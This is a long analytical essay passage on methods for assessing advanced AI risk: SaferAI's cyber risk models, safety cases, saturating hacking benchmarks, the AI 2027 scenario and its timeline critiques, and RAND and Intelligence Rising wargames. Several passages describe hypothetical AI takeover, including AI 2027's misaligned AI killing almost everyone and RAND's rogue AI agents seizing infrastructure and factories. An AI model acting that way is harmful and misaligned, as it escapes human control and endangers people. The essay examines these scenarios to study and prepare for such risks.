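With the AI systems of October 2025, estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most for email fraud by amateurs and fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. No single factor explained the increases across scenarios. The estimates showed no clear sign that AI would let ransomware groups move on to larger victims.

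The result in seven of the nine scenarios is weaker evidence than it sounds. The team chose scenarios in which it expected AI to matter, and eight of the nine rely only on the language model's estimates. The largest increase is in a scenario that depends on deceiving people, and neither benchmark tests deception.

The two decreases are doubtful as well. The language model reasoned that AI tools could slow down or mislead highly skilled attackers, which is possible. But Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. For a quantity with a range from a to b and a most likely value of m, their formula for the mean is

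mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose the baseline range is 1 to 21 and the most likely value is 2, so the mean is 5. If an estimator keeps the most likely value at 2 but gives a range of only 1 to 3, the mean falls to 2, which lowers the estimated risk by 60 percent. The language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. The drop in estimated risk is largest where the baseline is most lopsided, so it could also distort the ranking of scenarios.

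In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted what it called the first AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign. One case can't establish how much the risk has risen, but it makes the estimated decrease in espionage risk harder to believe.

Murray and colleagues give total losses with ranges for small-company ransomware, using the language model's estimates:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
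|---|---|---|---|
| Current in October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Solves the hardest benchmark tasks used | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The top of the first range is about 200 times the bottom. Its most likely value is almost the same as the $102 million baseline, yet this scenario is one of the seven in which risk rose, because the team compares means and a small chance of very large losses raises the mean. The comparison with the baseline is rough, since the $102 million is a simple product rather than the output of a simulation. The ranges cover only uncertainty about the average yearly loss, not how bad an exceptional year could be, and Murray and colleagues think the ranges probably underestimate risk where rare attacks cause most of the damage.

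They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but consider the results useful for relative comparisons, such as which defences to strengthen first. This warning is sensible, but for now it rules out one of the main uses the methodology paper proposes, comparing an AI system's risk with a legal limit. American aviation rules, for instance, require that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. If a regulator set a limit of $500 million a year for this type of ransomware, the first row of the table couldn't show whether current AI was above or below it.

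### How a risk model can support a safety case

Some AI companies have begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe for a particular use. A safety case divides that conclusion into smaller claims, gives evidence for each and lists conditions under which the argument would fail. It is therefore an argument model, while a risk model traces the causes leading from a hazard, such as an AI system's hacking ability, to a harm, such as a company's losses.

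*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety cases can't replace risk modelling. People writing a safety case look for enough evidence to support its conclusion, not for every way things could go wrong. They may also replace an untestable claim, such as "criminals can't use this system to break into companies", with a testable one, such as "the system failed these 40 tasks". The paper cites the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who warns that people trying to prove safety tend to overlook evidence against it. Risk modellers can overlook things too. SaferAI's choice of scenarios, for example, leans towards attacks that have happened before.

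Touzet and colleagues propose using risk models as evidence in safety cases. A developer might claim to have identified, estimated and reduced all the important hazards of a new system. Risk models can help show that the hazards were identified and estimated, but showing that they were reduced requires evidence about safeguards. SaferAI's models leave safeguards out because they assume that attackers have full use of the AI.

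An example with invented figures shows which part of the argument each method can supply. Suppose a risk model estimates that full access would add $200 million a year in losses, and tests suggest that safeguards stop 90 percent of misuse. The remaining added loss is $20 million a year, provided that blocked attackers don't switch to another system. The safety case then has to justify the 90 percent figure and the assumption about blocked attackers.

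Combining the two doesn't remove the weakness of long arguments, because a safety case that needs many claims to be true is still less certain than any one of those claims. Touzet and colleagues leave the level of acceptable risk to policymakers. They sketch an arrangement in which developers build the models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

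### Checking the estimates against real losses

Attackers rarely publicise their failures, and victims often keep quiet about successful attacks, so it is hard to check the baseline, let alone the effect of AI. Murray and colleagues suggest registering predictions before experiments that compare people's performance with and without AI. They also hope security firms will see some of the predicted changes in their own records. One model, for example, predicts a substantial increase in ransomware attacks per group once AI can solve all of BountyBench.

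That is a proper test, but it may not be decisive. In the language model's estimates, the most likely number of attempts per group rises from 200 to about 250. Ransomware statistics are so volatile that a change of this size could easily go unnoticed. In the surveys SaferAI used, the average cost of recovery fell by almost half in one year. Attackers' tools and companies' defences are also changing, so a rise in attacks wouldn't show that AI caused it.

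SaferAI's researchers defend publishing uncertain numbers by pointing to nuclear power. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, when work began on WASH-1400, a study of American reactor accidents, one adviser wondered whether anyone should attempt it before knowing how to do it properly. The study was heavily criticised when it came out in 1975, and the regulator rejected part of it four years later, but it let reviewers see the assumptions and argue about particular data sources. This precedent is a good reason to publish but a weaker reason to expect the estimates to become accurate, because criminals, unlike reactor parts, change their methods in response to defences.

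The method should extend most easily to harms that occur as distinct events. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a similar exercise in biology, with 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 percent. That estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

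Murray and colleagues think their method could also cover large-scale manipulation and loss of control over AI, although loss of control has no baseline without AI. They make no such claim for bias or disruption to the labour market. A gradual decline in wages has no attacker, number of attempts or moment of success, so there are no quantities to multiply in the formula. Manipulation may be a borderline case, because an analyst can count fraudulent messages but can't as easily identify when the public stops trusting the news.

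### Benchmark scores after the models of 2026

Converting a benchmark score into a level of ability was already rough in 2025. SaferAI's method requires a single difficulty level up to which the system can solve every task. The best system on BountyBench had solved five of the 47 tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. The team added these ranks to get 113, compared this with the sum of the ranks from 1 to 14, which is 105, and treated the system as able to solve only the 14 easiest tasks. The system had solved just two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks.

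AI progress in 2026 made the scale harder to use. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Britain's AI Security Institute says it estimated in November 2025 that the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means almost a sixfold increase in a year. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. A newer version of Mythos later completed all of the institute's simulated attacks, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

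Once systems solve every task on a benchmark, SaferAI's models assign them all the same risk, however much they differ. This is already a practical problem. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* found that scores were close to the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. On newer, harder tests, Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at turning software flaws into working attacks.

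Harder tests won't be enough if they measure different skills. The BIS, a bank owned by central banks, reports that Mythos passed 68.6 percent of the British institute's expert-level tasks and that GPT-5.5 did better. Neither model had reached the ceiling of that test, but the ranking is the opposite of Epoch AI's. A risk model that used only one of these tests could therefore rank the two systems wrongly. Using several benchmarks for each factor would help, but the number of combinations experts have to judge would grow quickly.

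Benchmark scores also don't show who has access to a system. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, whereas in SaferAI's models every attacker has it. *Cyber Superstorms* reports that Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 flaws in a single release of its Firefox browser, and that it shipped 423 security fixes in April 2026, more than in the previous 14 months combined. A higher score on BountyBench could therefore mean fewer weaknesses for criminals to exploit, at least in software whose makers have access to the system and the staff to fix the flaws.

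Users still have to install the repairs. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that releasing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can exploit it on every computer that hasn't been updated. SaferAI left defenders' responses out of its first models, reasoning that attackers usually adopt new tools faster. The Firefox experience suggests this isn't always true. A better model would include how long companies take to install fixes and whether defenders or attackers get a new system first. Both are easier to observe than most of the quantities SaferAI asked its experts to estimate.

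## Written scenarios as tests of a policy argument

SaferAI's first models leave out how defenders respond to new attacks. A written story can include such responses without quantifying each one, so it can help analysts check policies that depend on what other people do next. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts advanced AI, published a post on this idea in October 2025. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends that anyone proposing a policy try to write a plausible course of events in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether every actor is still following its own interests. If the story stops being believable, the proposal probably depends on an unstated premise.

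### A pause that nobody could check

One of the post's examples comes from the team's work on a later scenario, in which they wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had a system that could replace its best programmers. The abstract argument is that racing makes both countries take risks and a pause would end the race, so both should sign.

The writer then has to describe the month after the signing. Each government would gain by carrying on in secret, and each knows this about the other. The hidden premise is that each side can check whether the other has stopped, but much of the technology needed to check didn't exist. The team went back to an earlier point in the story and added a crash programme to develop it. They also changed their views on what governments should prioritise now.

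An argument map could have included the same premise, but normally without dates. "Inspectors can detect secret training" might become true only in 2032, too late to help a pause signed in 2028. A written scenario puts the events in order, which makes that kind of mistake easier to see.

Another example, retraining displaced workers, assumes that AI can't also do the jobs they move into. "Beat China to advanced AI" leaves open what the winner would do with a year's lead. A commenter on the post objects to the test of self-interest because leaders sometimes act out of pride or whim. The post allows for this if the writer gives the reason. That is sensible, but a writer could still use a leader's whim to make almost any agreement succeed or fail.

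Passing the test doesn't make a policy good. The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. It is reasonable to require a blueprint, but having one isn't enough to win the contract.

### How the team wrote AI 2027

The same group had already written *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025). In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates coding in early 2027. Its systems then improve their successors so fast that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, arrives within about a year. China steals OpenBrain's model and stays a few months behind. When the AI shows signs of having its own aims, a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they race on, and by 2030 the AI has killed almost everyone. In the other they slow down for a few months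 and make the AI safe.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the story, explained how the forecasts published with it had shaped it. The team forecast computing power early and put the figures straight into the narrative. For the AI's motives, they listed several hypotheses and used the most likely one, though Lifland recalled giving it a probability of only 10 or 20 percent. They used a model of how fast AI would progress once coding was automated to help space out the later milestones.

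The model that estimated when AI would automate coding had much less influence. The story's overall timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when writing began in 2024. His median had moved later by publication, but shifting the story by a year would have taken a lot of rewriting. Lifland described the timing models as mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning.

The influence of the tabletop exercises on the scenario is harder to trace. Kokotajlo and colleagues list wargames among their sources, and the AI Futures Project values them because each player pursues the interests of an assigned role. The exercises probably shaped what governments and companies do in the scenario more than when events happen. Kokotajlo and colleagues relied on judgment for much of the rest, including the bioweapon the AI uses in the first ending.

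The team also tried to write a happy ending that would work even if making AI safe took much longer than a few months, but Lifland said they couldn't make the international politics believable. This attempt was effectively scenario scrutiny, and it showed how much the published happy ending depends on luck.

### A curve that reaches infinity

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task its best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two models uses measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR's "time horizon" is how long a person takes to do the longest tasks that an AI can complete with a given reliability. In early 2025 it was 15 minutes at 80 percent reliability, and Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that it was doubling every 4.5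 months. Lifland's central guess was that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten working years. Reaching that from 15 minutes takes about 16 doublings, or six years at a constant pace.

But Lifland gave a 45 percent chance that growth would accelerate, and the model represented this by making each doubling take 10 percent less time than the one before. The time for n doublings is then

T = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

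Sixteen doublings now take about three years. T never exceeds 45 months, however large n becomes, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon in less than four years.

This is the main technical objection in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), written by a pseudonymous computational physicist. On such a curve, the starting point hardly matters. If AI could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks in 2025, instead of 15-minute ones, it would need 36 more doublings, but these would delay the superhuman coder by only eight months, compared with 13 years at a constant pace. titotal also objected that the 10 percent was a single fixed number with little argument behind it, although it strongly affected the result.

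The forecasters replied that a flawed model can still be the least bad one available, and that publishing it lets others see and criticize the reasoning. Lifland also withdrew an argument for acceleration after titotal pointed out that, if anything, it supported slower growth. Lifland still expects the curve to reach infinity eventually, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish when this will happen. He told AXRP that the shape of the curve is very hard to set and that he relied partly on intuition.

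Lifland had already revised both models in May 2025, the month before the critique appeared. The revision added uncertainty about the 10 percent, but most of the change came from better treatment of diminishing returns to research. These are the median dates for a superhuman coder:

| Forecaster | Time-horizon model | Second model | Overall judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, April 2025 | August 2027 | December 2028 | 2030 |
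| Jurkovic, April 2025 | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| FutureSearch, April 2025 | not used | 2032 | 2033 |
| Lifland, May 2025 | February 2029 | March 2030 | not revised |

The second model starts from a test of AI research skills and adds time for abilities that the test doesn't cover. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, ran it with its own inputs and got a date five years later than Jurkovic's. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* explains that its forecasters then added another year, partly because governments might intervene. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a coding error that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research along the way. The error changed the median by about nine months.

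None of this changed the story, because its date hadn't come from the model. titotal suspects that people took *AI 2027* seriously because it combined a compelling story with rigorous-looking research. If so, many readers probably thought the date came from the model, which was only used to support it.

### The forecast in late 2026

Newspapers reported in January 2026 that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, some of them had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with new medians. Even within a single forecast, the most likely year and the median can be years apart, because the probability can peak in 2027 and still be substantial for much later dates. The team admits that it hadn't displayed its old medians prominently.

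By then the team had replaced the model. The new one forecasts when AI will reach "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for this from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), made the forecast less dependent on time horizons. Its main measure is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated this speedup at 2 and thought an automated coder would correspond to about 20. The speedup minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings. He estimated five months per doubling, which gives 21 months, or around spring 2028.

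This avoids the worst problem with the old curve, but the starting value is uncertain. Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at 4 on average. With that figure and a doubling time of 3.5 months, the wait is nine months. With Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04 and a doubling time of five months, it is nearly four years. He became slightly more confident because he got similar dates from time horizons and company revenue, but this is weak confirmation because he chose the inputs for all three estimates.

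The team also estimates that AI has progressed at 70 to 90 percent of the speed in *AI 2027*. If it continues at 75 percent, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, slightly later than in the story. The politics have matched less well, because China has not merged its AI projects as it does in the story in mid-2026. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, gives a 60 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035. All these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible, so they exclude the kind of slowdown a government might want to test.

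### The promised plan

*Scenario Scrutiny* promised a scenario showing what the American government should do and a "policy playbook" arguing for it. The scenario appeared on 9 July 2026, when Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that it called for a "verified slowdown" agreed by the United States and China. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* introduces it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, government action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The announcement calls the proposal "Plan A" and doesn't mention a separate playbook.

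The team had therefore written the long slowdown that they had been unable to write for *AI 2027*. Failing to write a scenario for a policy is a good reason to look for a missing step, but it doesn't prove that the policy can't work.

Critics doubt that the new story is politically plausible. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that a scenario can't test a policy if it simply assumes the political change the policy needs. He reports that individual authors give the plan a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. Their analysis also gives about a 48 percent chance that the agreement collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, defends including unlikely events, arguing that a scenario without any would be even less likely. That is true of background events, but this plan depends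 on the agreement. By the team's own standard, the story has to explain why both governments would sign. A reader of the announcement adds that the American government in the story never considers taking over the AI companies, despite strong political reasons to do so.

### Stories with and without a transparency rule

If the person proposing a policy also writes the story that tests it, they can make the policy look good. In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) had the language model GPT-4 write the stories and asked other people to judge them. The policy was Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which sets transparency duties for certain AI systems. In many of the stories, it appears as a label on news items written by AI.

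The researchers started with 50 harms that generative AI might cause through the news media, such as sensationalism and job losses. For each harm, GPT-4 wrote three stories set in the United States in 2029, then rewrote them after receiving the text of the law. Two of the researchers checked whether the stories depicted the intended harm. They dropped 11 harms that GPT-4 couldn't depict reliably, including discrimination, which left 117 pairs of original and rewritten stories.

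They recruited 234 people in the United States through an online platform, and each person rated three pairs on scales from 1 to 5. Six people rated each pair, and three of them saw the version with the law first. The average severity rating for the harm was 3.66 without the law and 0.38 lower with it. The average rating for how many people the harm could affect fell by 0.23, while plausibility stayed at about 3.9.

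Severity fell significantly in seven of ten groups of harms, including work, politics and well-being, but not in education, security or social cohesion. The results for education and security come from only six pairs of stories each, so they are weak evidence that the law wouldn't help there. The largest fall, 0.89 for legal rights, comes from just three stories about copyright. One harm, weariness with the media, seemed slightly worse with the law, perhaps because labels give people more information to deal with.

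The ratings measure how people react to GPT-4's account of what the law would do. In one story, a reader called Mary feels trapped in partisan news. Once labels appear, she questions what she reads and looks for human-written articles with opposing arguments, and the severity rating drops by two points. In another, a fabricated scandal drives a politician out of a race, but in the rewritten version everyone pays attention to a fact-check. Both improvements depend on people noticing labels and acting on them. GPT-4 wrote that behavior into the stories, and the study didn't test whether it would happen.

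The raters also knew that the second story was a rewritten version of the first, which may have encouraged them to look for a difference. Barnett and colleagues recommend the method for brainstorming and for choosing which policies deserve a proper trial, and they say testing it with policymakers is crucial. A newer model could probably write about some of the harms that GPT-4 could not, but it could just as easily write as if the law works.

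### Vivid details and convenient stories

A story, like any chain of steps, becomes less probable with each added detail, but the detail can also make it seem more likely. "A defector reveals a hidden data centre and the pause collapses" is easier to picture than "the pause fails", although it is only one of the ways a pause could fail. Psychologists call this problem the simulation heuristic. The AI Futures Project acknowledges it and warns that writers can become too attached to their own scenario. Readers also have trouble telling a firm forecast from an arbitrary detail, because both sound equally certain in the prose.

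The author's view of the future can also decide the result in advance. One of the post's examples is liability law, which makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause. In the world of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has a system that speeds up its research fiftyfold and may have dangerous aims, while a Chinese rival is two months behind. The threat of a lawsuit would hardly affect whether OpenBrain keeps using the system, so liability looks irrelevant. In a story about criminals misusing AI products, the courts still function and liability gives companies a reason to take care.

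The post accepts that people may prefer the second story. For a scenario in which a policy matters, it suggests asking how likely the scenario is and how far the writer had to depart from their main expectations to reach it. These are questions about probability, which can't be answered from the story itself.

The best reply to both objections is that scenario scrutiny searches for failures and doesn't estimate how likely they are. A software tester who crashes a program with a strange input has found a real fault, even if few users would type it. Scenario scrutiny works well when the fault doesn't depend much on the story. Almost any pause between countries that distrust each other needs a way to check compliance, whoever is ahead and whenever they sign. The case against liability is less general because it depends on a close race and a dangerous system. After finding a fault, an analyst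 should change the surrounding events and see whether the fault remains.

The reply is less helpful when a policy survives, since one success in a story written by the policy's own supporter is weak evidence. Several scenarios written by other people are a better test. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six major uncertainties into five contrasting futures. The scenarios deliberately leave out any policy response by the government, so officials can add the same proposal to all five and see in which ones it fails. They could also ask an opponent of the proposal to write what happens next.

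## Role-playing exercises on advanced AI

Officials who want to know how an opponent would respond to a plan can also ask someone to play that opponent, so that no single author controls the story. AI 2027 drew on about 25 such exercises. Two other programmes have published lessons from their games. Intelligence Rising is a strategy game in which teams race to build advanced AI. The Day After AGI exercises, run by the American research institute RAND, put a group of presidential advisers in a sudden crisis. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as people, though researchers disagree about the definition.

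### Racing for transformative AI

Intelligence Rising began in 2018 as a free-form exercise, and its designers gave it firmer rules the next year. Some teams play the American and Chinese governments, while others play developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. They compete to build radically transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

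Each turn, a team decides what research to fund, what to release and how to deal with the other teams. Research follows a technology tree, which shows the capabilities a developer needs before it can work on more advanced ones. Policy moves are much less constrained. A government might subsidise a company, restrict exports, propose a treaty or order a theft. No rulebook could list the effects of all such moves, so facilitators judge how plausible each one is and what follows from it. They then describe the new state of the world before the next turn.

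Suppose the American government bans chip exports and Baidu's team responds by trying to steal a model from Alphabet. The technology tree shows what Baidu could build with the model. The facilitators decide whether the theft succeeds, and might consider how much Alphabet has spent on security. Meanwhile, the Chinese government's team may be offering the Americans a treaty, unaware of what Baidu is doing.

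In 2024 the three lead facilitators described what they had learned from 43 games, played over nearly four years from September 2020. They concluded that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding a catastrophe. Teams often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, since a lead is worth little if a rival can copy the leader's model. Unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of the race.

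That last conclusion depends heavily on the design. If the designers make advanced AI dangerous and give the teams reasons to compete, they almost guarantee that cooperation will be valuable. The trouble with agreements is more interesting because the teams choose whether to sign and whether to cheat, although the facilitators help decide whether cheating works and whether anyone finds out. The lessons are also the facilitators' own reflections on games they ran. To estimate how often agreements fail, an analyst would need a fixed definition of failure and someone other than the facilitators to do the counting.

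### Two hours with the National Security Council

RAND's format is older than the current concern about AGI. RAND researchers first used "The Day After" exercises to study nuclear proliferation. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a later version about a conflict between the United States and its allies on one side and Iran on the other. The team ran this version six times between January and June 1995, revising it as they went.

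In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain that they revived the format because they think the effects of AGI are too uncertain for the American government to deal with mainly through laws passed in advance. They think policy is more likely to develop in response to crises, so it makes sense to rehearse some.

Ten to sixteen people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Participants need no preparation, and the exercise takes two hours. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. In the first turn, an expert briefs the participants, who discuss their options and agree on advice to the president. In the second turn, the crisis develops,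 usually for the worse, and they advise the president again. Some groups then work backwards to identify what the government could have done beforehand.

Notetakers record which judgments the discussion depended on, which capabilities participants wished they had, and which plans they wanted to have ready. Girven, who works on the exercises, says the team had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times by autumn 2025. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations. Reports on individual scenarios began to appear in October 2025 in the series Infinite Potential.

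### A pandemic and a cyberattack

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI. The virus causes a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

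The participants' advice depended on disputed judgments about whether AI merely adds to existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and whether the government should restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them. They also had to decide what would justify escalation, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security. They most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning, but also asked for ways to monitor the spread of biological weapons and for more intelligence and counterintelligence work. Early warning probably came first partly because it is useful whichever side is right in the other disputes, though the exercise's pandemic scenario may also have influenced the participants.

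In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the participants learn that the attackers are AI agents acting on their own. The agents have spread around the world, seized factories and given no sign of what they want.

RAND ran this scenario four times in 2025. In the first turn, participants' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The government could hardly prepare for a confrontation with China over Taiwan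 while asking for its help. Participants therefore looked for measures that would be useful whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

Once they knew about the AI agents, all four groups wanted to counterattack but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which would destroy electronics over a wide area. All four also wanted to shut down only the most dangerous machines, but doubted that the government could do it. Doing so would have required help from the companies that make and operate the machines, some of them abroad. The groups also lacked backup systems for essential services and a private channel to Beijing, set up before any crisis, for discussing rogue AI. Two groups discussed what to ask of the public. Some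 participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared they would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

Some of these gaps appeared in Europe too. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran the format with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, and reported the results in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed its developer. The officials could not independently assess the model and had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them. They also spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, so they wanted thresholds agreed in advance. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model for anyone to download, and any influence the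 government had over FlowGPT's developer no longer mattered.

Requests for independent technical expertise from officials in several countries are better evidence than a request from one group. This evidence is still weaker than it seems, because any exercise that withholds information will lead participants to ask for it. Robot Insurgency withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn by design, and participants concluded that the government needed to be able to identify attackers quickly. They may well be right, but the scenario was almost bound to lead them to that conclusion.

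### From a game to a model

Analysts can still use results like these to find what an argument model has left out. For example, an analyst might model the argument that a careful company with a year's lead over its rivals can spend six months on safety work and stay ahead. The diagram might contain only the size of the lead, the length of the delay and the chance that a less careful rival gets ahead.

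Intelligence Rising suggests a missing variable, theft of the leader's model, with an arrow to the size of the lead. Suppose the rival gets ahead with a probability of 10 percent if the lead is intact and 60 percent after a theft. If the chance of theft is 40 percent, the overall figure is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 60 = 30 percent

which is three times what the analyst would have calculated without the new arrow. Better security that cut the chance of theft to 10 percent would bring the overall figure down to 15. The original diagram had no place for security spending, so nobody could have used it to compare that spending with a shorter delay. All these numbers are invented. Theft is hardly an obscure idea, but someone writing from the leader's point of view can easily forget it.

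Robot Insurgency adds a step to Carlsmith's argument. If his earlier premises hold, he puts the chance of a trillion dollars of damage at 65 percent, and he goes no higher mainly because he expects smaller accidents to come first and provoke a response. In the exercise, the response depended on whom officials blamed, so the chain should read

smaller accident → whom officials blame → response

If a response succeeds 60 percent of the time when officials recognise that an AI is out of control, but only 10 percent of the time when they blame China, and the two judgments are equally likely, its overall chance of success is 35 percent. Mistaking an accident for a Chinese attack might even make things worse.

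Repeated behaviour is harder to use. In all four runs, after learning that AI agents were responsible, participants said that cooperation with China would be vital. Entering 100 percent in the table would be a mistake, because four runs are only weak evidence that more than half of all possible committees would react this way. Even if the four groups were a random sample of such committees, which is a generous assumption, a reaction shared by only half of them would still appear in all four runs with probability (1/2)⁴, or about 6 percent.

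An analyst might reasonably use a range of 50 to 95 percent and check whether the conclusion is the same at both ends. If it is, a better estimate is unnecessary. If it isn't, more runs would help only a little, because the range describes what American officials would want. Nobody in these exercises plays China, so they provide no evidence that Beijing would agree.

RAND's Two Moonshots scenario came closer to producing a list of cruxes. In it, China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, then an American company announces that it already has AGI and asks for government support. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found over six runs that participants' advice followed from their other beliefs. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted faster and more aggressive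 action, while those who worried more about the technology's dangers were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

### Who plays, and who decides what happens

RAND invited people whose offices dealt with AI or might have to, then added others recommended by invitees and its own experts. Some had already expressed an interest in AI policy. This is a sensible way to recruit knowledgeable participants, but it probably under-represents officials who think AGI is a distraction, some of whom would be in the real meeting.

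The four Robot Insurgency runs had 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In one run, nine of the twelve participants were junior analysts. The 50 participants took part in only four discussions, and answers within a run aren't independent because one persuasive participant, such as a former deputy secretary, can sway the whole group. The team also made small changes to the scenario between runs.

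In Intelligence Rising, facilitators decide whether many of the players' actions succeed. A facilitator who believes that treaties between rivals rarely last may unintentionally run games in which they rarely do. Facilitators have less to decide in RAND's exercises, because the designers write both turns beforehand. The second turn therefore happens whatever participants recommend in the first, so they can't learn whether their advice made the crisis worse. RAND analysts who watched the games then chose the key issues from the notes, and their expectations could also affect the result.

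Players in both games face no real consequences, such as losing an election, a job or a relative. Two hours is also very short for a decision about war. It's hard to say which way this biases the results. People may be bolder when nothing is at stake, or they may cooperate more readily because no voters are watching.

A scenario's assumptions can also be mistaken for findings. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026. The games started from the premise that advanced AI causes profound economic disruption, and players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly. Their agreement that disruption is coming therefore adds very little to what the designers had assumed, though their ideas about unemployment insurance might be valuable.

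In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) makes a broader complaint of this kind. He is responding to a news report that AI companies are hurrying to brief Congress and rehearsing for the aftermath of a catastrophic cyberattack, which they expect within six to twelve months. He argues that American cybersecurity policy has followed the same pattern for thirty years: experts imagine a disaster, journalists treat the fact that serious people are imagining it as evidence of the threat, and the resulting fear has the effect that the disaster was supposed to have. He criticizes the companies and the press, not RAND's method, but a headline about officials "overwhelmed" by rogue AI would invite readers to mistake an exercise for evidence in the same way.

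The designers mostly make modest claims for these exercises. Girven says the aim is preparedness rather than prediction, and Smith and colleagues recommend games for problems in which nobody yet knows which factors matter or how they are related. For these purposes, having few runs and unrepresentative players does limited harm. If one group discovers that its responses to China and to a rogue AI are incompatible, that finding is valid even if no other group notices the conflict. The lists of priorities need more support, because calling early warning the most important capability is a comparison, and different players or a different scenario could easily produce a different order. Girven also calls the exercises a growing empirical base for understanding how people reason about AGI, but that use requires better sampling than RAND has done so far. He doesn't compare how well officials prepare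 with and without the exercises, so the claim about preparedness is plausible but untested.

### Role-play against real decisions

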